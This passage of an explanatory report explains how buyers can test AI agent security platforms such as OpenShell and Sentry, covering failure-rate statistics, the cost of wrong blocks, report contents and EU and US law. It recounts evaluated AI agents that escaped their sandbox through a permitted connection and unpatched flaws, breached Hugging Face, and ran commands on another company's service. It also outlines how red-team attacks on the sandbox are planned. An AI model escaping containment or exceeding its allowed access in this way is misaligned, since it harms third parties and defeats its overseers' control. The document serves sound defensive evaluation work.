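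Suppose the sales agent attempts 200 tasks each way, with these invented results:

| Measure | Without the platform | With the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 184 | 174 |
| Legitimate actions blocked | 0 | 31 |
| Typical time per task | 6 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| Requests for human approval | 0 | 90 |

The company lost 10 of its 184 successful tasks to the platform, or about 5%. If each approval takes two minutes, staff also spend three hours on approvals. What is acceptable depends on the job, so the company has to set its limits before it sees the figures. If its limit was a loss of 3% of tasks, the platform fails. A better policy might fix this without a change of product, but the company would then have to go back to step 2.

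A low number of blocked actions may mean that staff are approving everything. The tester can mix in requests that staff ought to refuse, such as access to the file-sharing site, and count how many they approve. A person who approves 90 requests a day is part of the enforcement, and no other step tests that person's decisions.

Approvals last as long as the sandbox, so by the end of the week the policy may be much looser than the one on the form. The tester should save the final policy and repeat step 2 with it.

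### Testing the Hugging Face statement

Justin Boitano of Nvidia told reporters that the platform "could have stopped the breach" at Hugging Face. A tester can check this by rebuilding the event and running it again. A good test should establish two things. The first is whether any settings would have stopped the agents, which is enough to make the statement true. The second, which matters more to a lab choosing a product, is whether the settings that sensible people would have chosen in advance would have stopped them.

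The rebuilt environment needs a copy of the sandbox that OpenAI's agents started in, the internal services they could use, and servers that stand in for Hugging Face's. Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026) summarises Hugging Face's reconstruction of the incident. The agents exploited eight or nine previously unknown flaws in a self-hosted software server, left through a network connection that the rules permitted, and then ran commands on another company's code-testing service. The copy therefore has to include the permitted connection and the old, unpatched software. Leaving out the connection would make the test too easy for Nvidia's OpenShell, which blocks unlisted hosts by default. If the agents needed the software server for their work, any usable policy would have listed it. The result might then depend on whether anyone had restricted the server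 itself, which was outside the agents' sandbox. Only OpenAI and Hugging Face have the records needed to rebuild the environment accurately, so both would have to cooperate.

The people who choose the settings must not know the route, or they will just block it. They should get what a lab would have had before the breach: a description of the planned tests, a list of services the agents need, and Nvidia's guides. Since the outline of the route is now public, the tester should also build a second environment with different weaknesses, so that nobody gains an advantage from following the news. The team chooses its settings for both environments before the first run and can't change them afterwards.

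Testers also have to choose a software version. Testing the current version shows whether the platform would stop a similar attack today. But Boitano was assuming that labs had adopted the platform early, and the July version of OpenShell probably still had the flaws that Nvidia patched in August. A fair test of Boitano's statement therefore uses the July version for at least some runs.

The tester then runs the same attack under four conditions:

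| Condition | Controls in place |
|---|---|
| No tool | Only the controls that OpenAI had in July |
| Default settings | OpenShell with the hosts that the work requires, and request rules left in audit mode |
| Enforce mode | The same policy, with violations blocked |
| Enforce mode with Sentry | The same policy, plus the monitor on a BlueField-4 and automatic quarantine |

Each run starts from a fresh copy, and the tester randomizes the order of the runs. The agents get the same instructions and computing budget every time. The tester needs enough runs to tell a real difference from luck. GPT-5.6 Sol should be one of the attackers because it took part in the original breach. The other model involved was never released, so the tester would have to get access to it from OpenAI or use a current model such as GPT-6.2 Astra. A current model may be stronger, and its training data may include accounts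 of the breach, so the tester should report its results separately.

For each run, a reviewer who doesn't know which condition applied examines the records of the copied servers and notes how far the agents got, from staying in the sandbox to reaching the simulated internet, breaking into the copy of Hugging Face or taking data from it. Breaking in counts as a breach. The agents must also still be able to do the hacking exercises they were given, because a platform that prevents breaches by making the evaluation impossible is no more useful than cancelling it.

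Even in audit mode, OpenShell's log might prompt a person to stop the agents, but in June OpenAI's staff received an alert and let the evaluation continue. When testing the default settings, the tester should therefore also show the log to security staff on an ordinary shift, without warning them about the attack, and record whether they step in and how long it takes.

| Outcome | What it would show |
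|---|---|
| The agents rarely break in, even with no tool | The copy is inaccurate or the attackers are too weak, so the test can't settle the question |
| They break in with no tool, but not with default settings | The platform would probably have stopped the breach for any lab that had installed it and listed only the hosts it needed |
| They break in with default settings, but not in enforce mode | The platform could have stopped it, but only for a lab that had changed the default |
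| They break in with OpenShell in enforce mode, but not with Sentry | The protection came from the part that needs Nvidia's hardware |
| They break in under all four conditions | The platform would not have stopped the breach with settings chosen in advance |

If the agents break in under all four conditions, Boitano's claim might still be true, because it says only "could". To find out, the tester repeats the attack with Sentry, using settings written by people who know the route. If the agents still get through, the claim is very probably false. If the new settings stop them, the claim is true only in the sense that almost any firewall could have stopped the breach if its owner had known which connection to close.

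## Reading the results and deciding how far to rely on the tool

Suppose the sales agent runs 300 times on a test copy of the company's systems and never leaks the table. A platform that leaked once in every 200 runs would still have a 22% chance of getting through all 300 without a leak. The buyer therefore needs to know how high the failure rate could be even after a clean test.

### What a clean result shows

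If a platform fails in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The shortcut 3/n works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A platform with a failure rate above the bound would pass all n trials less than 5% of the time, which is why people call it a 95% bound.

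| Runs, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures the bound allows at 10,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 a day |
| 300 | 1% | About 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 a day |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | One every ten days |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test can't show that. The Gemini model's ten failed attacks on the last version of Tether correspond to the first row of the table. At six minutes a run, the 300,000 runs in the last row would take 100 copies of the agent about 12 days.

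The runs also have to be independent and resemble the agent's real work. If the tester repeats 30 tasks ten times each, the repeats may add little information, and the bound could be closer to the 10% that 30 runs would give. A tester who uses only easy tasks learns nothing about long, awkward tasks, where agents are more likely to drift.

If one of 300 runs fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 1.6%. The seller will probably fix the flaw and ask for a new test. The count of runs then restarts at zero, because the earlier runs used different software. The report should mention every restart, because showing only the clean set of runs gives the seller the same advantage as publishing only the best of five tests.

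### Why the formula doesn't cover an attacker

The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of failure. That is reasonable for accidents, such as an agent that uploads a table because the mail server rejected it. But an attacker who learns from each refusal will try something else. Once the attacker finds a path, it works every time until somebody closes it, so a platform with no failures in 300 runs could fail in all of the next 10,000.

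The kernel flaw behind the break-out from Vercel's sandbox was a weakness of this kind. Customers could have run any number of ordinary jobs and probably never triggered it, but a skilled team soon found it. The attacker's ability matters just as much. Nobody could have predicted GPT-6.2 Astra's success on the Zero Energy network from more failed runs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

For attacks, a report should therefore describe the search instead of giving a failure rate. An invented example:

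Two people who had previously found container escapes worked with GPT-6.2 Astra for 15 days and used $20,000 of computing. They found eight of the ten weaknesses planted in test copies and no way out of the real version. They tried 34 of the 41 paths on the list, but not the shared folders, the DPU's management network or timing channels.

The planted weaknesses give a rough idea of how likely the attackers were to miss a real flaw. If a real flaw were about as hard to find as the planted ones, the attackers would miss it about one time in five. Flaws that the developers missed are probably harder to find, so the attackers would likely miss them more often.

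The list of untried paths is useful because the buyer can act on it without waiting for another test, for example by removing the shared folders or putting the DPU's management tools on a separate network.

### What wrong blocks cost

A control that wrongly blocks only 0.5% of legitimate actions sounds accurate. At a company whose agents make 2 million tool calls a day, it causes

2,000,000 × 0.005 = 10,000 interruptions a day

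If a person needs two minutes to deal with each wrong block, the company needs about 333 hours of work a day, or 42 full-time staff. Long tasks are the most likely to be interrupted. If an agent makes 100 calls in a task, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one wrong block is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%.

Few companies would hire 42 people for this, so operators will be tempted to switch the rules to audit mode or approve every request without reading it. Either choice removes much of the protection that the tests measured. A somewhat looser rule that stays in force can be safer than a strict one that the company abandons after a week.

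A report should break down wrong blocks by cause as well as giving the total, because some causes are easier to fix than others. With fixed rules, one host missing from the allowlist might account for 6,000 of the 10,000 interruptions, and an operator can add it in a minute. An AI judge's mistakes are usually more scattered and have no such quick fix.

### What a usable report contains

Another team should be able to repeat the test from the report, and a buyer should be able to tell whether the result applies to their own system. That requires:

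- the written claim, with the exact versions of the platform, kernel and firmware, and a copy of the policy file;
- the result for every path, and a list of the paths that nobody tried;
- what each control did when the tester broke it;
- the attackers' experience, the models they used and the dates, their time and computing budget, and how many planted weaknesses they found;
- counts of all runs, including restarts and discarded runs, with the reasons;
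- the effect on ordinary work, measured with the same settings as the attacks;
- who paid for the test, who chose the attacks and what the seller removed from the report;
- the changes after which the result no longer applies.

A one-page certificate with a score leaves out nearly all of this. Even if the seller withholds details of a working attack, the report can still include its severity and the affected part of the product.

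### When a report expires

| Change | Why the old result may not hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the platform, kernel or DPU firmware | It may contain new flaws or different defaults | The tests of paths and broken controls, and the attacks if the enforcement code has changed |
| Altered settings | Removing one `enforcement: enforce` line turns a block into a log entry | The tests of every path the setting affects |
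| A new tool connection | It adds paths that nobody has tried | The path tests, including combinations of the new tool with the old ones |
| A stronger model, as the agent or as a likely attacker | It may find a path that earlier attackers missed | The attacks |

Some of these changes happen without any decision by the company. If the owner of an outside MCP server adds a function that deletes records, the agent gains a new way to delete them even though the company hasn't changed its own settings.

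A company shouldn't postpone a security update to keep its report valid, because a version with a known flaw is usually more dangerous than an untested new one. It can automate the simpler tests and run them on every update, often within hours, and save the expensive attacks for larger changes. Attestation can then confirm that the servers are running the version covered by the latest report.

The attack results should also have an expiry date, even if nothing else changes. The AI Security Institute's February estimate implies that the length of hacking tasks models can complete grows about 2.4-fold in six months. Six months is therefore a reasonable limit, but the results should expire sooner if a much stronger model appears.

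### How much evidence each use needs

The evidence a company needs depends on what the agent could do if the platform failed completely.

| Use | Evidence to have first | Safeguards that must remain |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with disposable test data | The documentation, and a quick check that the rules block | No real credentials or personal data; a spending limit; a machine that staff can wipe |
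| Office work with internal data, such as the sales report | Tests of paths and broken controls with the company's own settings | Read-only keys; limits on where messages can go; backups; logs that the agent can't reach |
| Changes to production systems, such as refunds | An independent report with recent attacks by strong models and the cost to ordinary work | Caps in the billing system; a person's approval for large or irreversible actions; backups that staff have practised restoring; someone on call who can stop the agent |
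| Tests of unreleased models, especially of their hacking ability | The same kind of report, with the attacks repeated for each new model | A physically separate network wherever the test allows it; invented data; worthless credentials; an automatic pause after serious alerts; a named person who can end the test |

The remaining safeguards often limit losses more than further testing does. Suppose a billing agent handles 10,000 enquiries a day, and each failure means a $450 refund to someone who is owed nothing. After 300 clean runs, the upper bound is 100 failures a day, or $45,000. After 300,000 clean runs, it falls to an average of $45 a day, provided nobody is attacking. If genuine refunds come to about $5,000 a day, a daily cap of $6,000 in the billing system limits the loss without any test runs. The cap also holds if an attacker gets past the platform, as long as the agent can't change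 it.

Deciding how far to rely on a platform is hardest when testing an unreleased model, because the model may be more capable than any that has attacked the platform. A report based on attacks by GPT-6.2 Astra is only weak evidence of how well the platform would withstand its successor. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Before relying on the platform, a lab can let the new model attack it behind an outer barrier that doesn't depend on the platform.

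### What European law requires

Two European laws apply to parts of this market. The AI Act requires records of what some AI systems do, and the Cyber Resilience Act will require outside assessment of some security products. As of December 2026, most of the relevant duties have not yet started:

| Duty | Applies to | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products, including products already on sale | 11 September 2026 |
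| Automatic logging under the AI Act, and keeping the logs | High-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act | New digital products, and older ones after a substantial modification | 11 December 2027 |
| Automatic logging under the AI Act, and keeping the logs | High-risk AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

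High-risk AI systems must allow events to be recorded automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Suppliers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Other laws, especially on personal data, can change the period.

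The European Union set the current dates for these duties in an amending law of July 2026. Systems put on the market before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

An agent that prepares sales reports is probably not high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants would normally be. Even for high-risk agents, these articles require only recording. A platform that logs every action and blocks none could satisfy them, so a seller's promise of "AI Act logging" doesn't show that the platform enforces rules. The buyer also has to check that the logs are kept long enough. Argus, for example, keeps a limited number of old files on the DPU, so an operator who needs six months of records has to send them elsewhere.

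The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) lists hypervisors (software that runs virtual machines), container runtimes, firewalls and intrusion detection systems as "class II" important products. From 11 December 2027, their makers will need either an assessment by a notified body (an assessor authorised by an EU country) or a suitable European security certificate, because their own declaration that the products comply will not be enough.

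The act has two large gaps. First, makers of open-source products in this class may assess themselves if they publish the technical documentation. Second, the act applies to products, and it covers a cloud service only when a product needs the service to work and the product's maker is responsible for the service. AWS's AgentCore is therefore probably outside its scope, at least when a customer uses it as an ordinary cloud service.

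It is less clear how the act would classify Nvidia's platform. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) classifies products by their core function, so a product does not fall into class II just because it includes a firewall. OpenShell manages sandboxes but relies on Docker or Podman to run containers, and its proxy filters traffic much as a firewall does. If OpenShell falls into class II, Nvidia could still use the open-source route. Sentry, which watches a server for signs of a break-in and can respond, looks more like an intrusion prevention system. If regulators agree, any version that includes proprietary parts would probably need an outside assessment.

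The type examination, one of the permitted routes, offers some protection against makers who shop around for a favourable result. The maker chooses the notified body, much as the factories in Gujarat chose their auditors, but it must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body. A body that refuses a certificate must also inform the other notified bodies. Changes that may affect compliance need additional approval, so a certificate doesn't automatically cover later versions.

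However, the notified body may release its evaluation report only if the maker agrees, so a buyer could see a certificate without learning which attacks the assessors tried. The assessment also can't cover a customer's own policy file. The act requires products to be secure by default, though, and request rules that start in audit mode arguably don't meet that requirement.

The technical standards are still incomplete. In an April draft of *Cybersecurity requirements for Virtualisation Execution Stack (VES) and Container Execution Stack (CES)* (2026), which covers hypervisors and container runtimes, ETSI warned readers to expect substantial changes. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* gives 18 November as the date of the first finished standard of any kind under the act.

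### An American case over a safety claim

In the United States, a seller can face legal action for a safety claim it can't support. In November 2024, the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, took action against Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-powered weapon scanners used in more than 800 schools. According to the FTC's complaint, Evolv advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items.

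In October 2022, a school's scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. Officials increased the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. The scanners had also flagged laptops, binders and water bottles. Operators of agent platforms face the same tradeoff between missing attacks and blocking legitimate actions. A seller who claims to do well on both should have figures for both, measured at the same settings.

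The proposed settlement would prohibit Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy, its tests or their results. It would also let certain schools cancel contracts they signed between April 2022 and June 2023. All five commissioners voted to file the case, although one of them opposed the right to cancel (Holyoak, 2024).

The case is relevant to agent platforms because Evolv's customers were institutions, and its claim to detect "all weapons" was about as broad as Nvidia's claim that an agent "cannot modify or bypass" its controls. The case doesn't show that Nvidia's claim is unlawful. Because the FTC and Evolv settled, no court decided how much testing is enough. The FTC also acted two years after the stabbing, and enforcement that slow wouldn't help a company choosing a product now.

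### Terms a buyer can ask for

A buyer can write some of these protections into the contract. The amended EU AI Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), will require the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools and components to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of publicly available open-source tools are exempt. This duty starts on the same dates as the logging rules.

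Other buyers have to negotiate. Useful terms include:

- **A precise warranty.** The seller promises what the written claim says, for the listed versions and settings. If a second person can reproduce a failure, the buyer may cancel and get its money back.
- **Testing rights.** The buyer may test the product, hire outsiders to attack it and publish the results, including failures, after giving the seller time to fix any flaws.
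- **All the reports.** The seller provides every evaluation it has commissioned of the current version, including any report by a notified body.
- **Warnings.** The seller reports serious flaws within 72 hours and announces changes to default settings before they take effect.
- **Updates.** The seller provides free security updates for a stated number of years, separately from new features, so that the buyer can fix a flaw without having to retest everything.
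- **Records.** The buyer can export complete logs during the contract and for at least six months afterwards.
- **Help after an incident.** The seller preserves its own records and gives the buyer's investigators access to them.

These terms are easier to get for paid products. Anyone can download OpenShell without negotiating a contract, and open-source licences normally disclaim all warranties. A buyer has more leverage when paying for the BlueField card, a support contract or installation. Sellers will resist open-ended liability, since one escaped agent could cause losses far greater than the price of the product. If a seller will accept only one of these terms, the right to test and publish is probably the best choice, because it helps the buyer find failures before they cause a loss.
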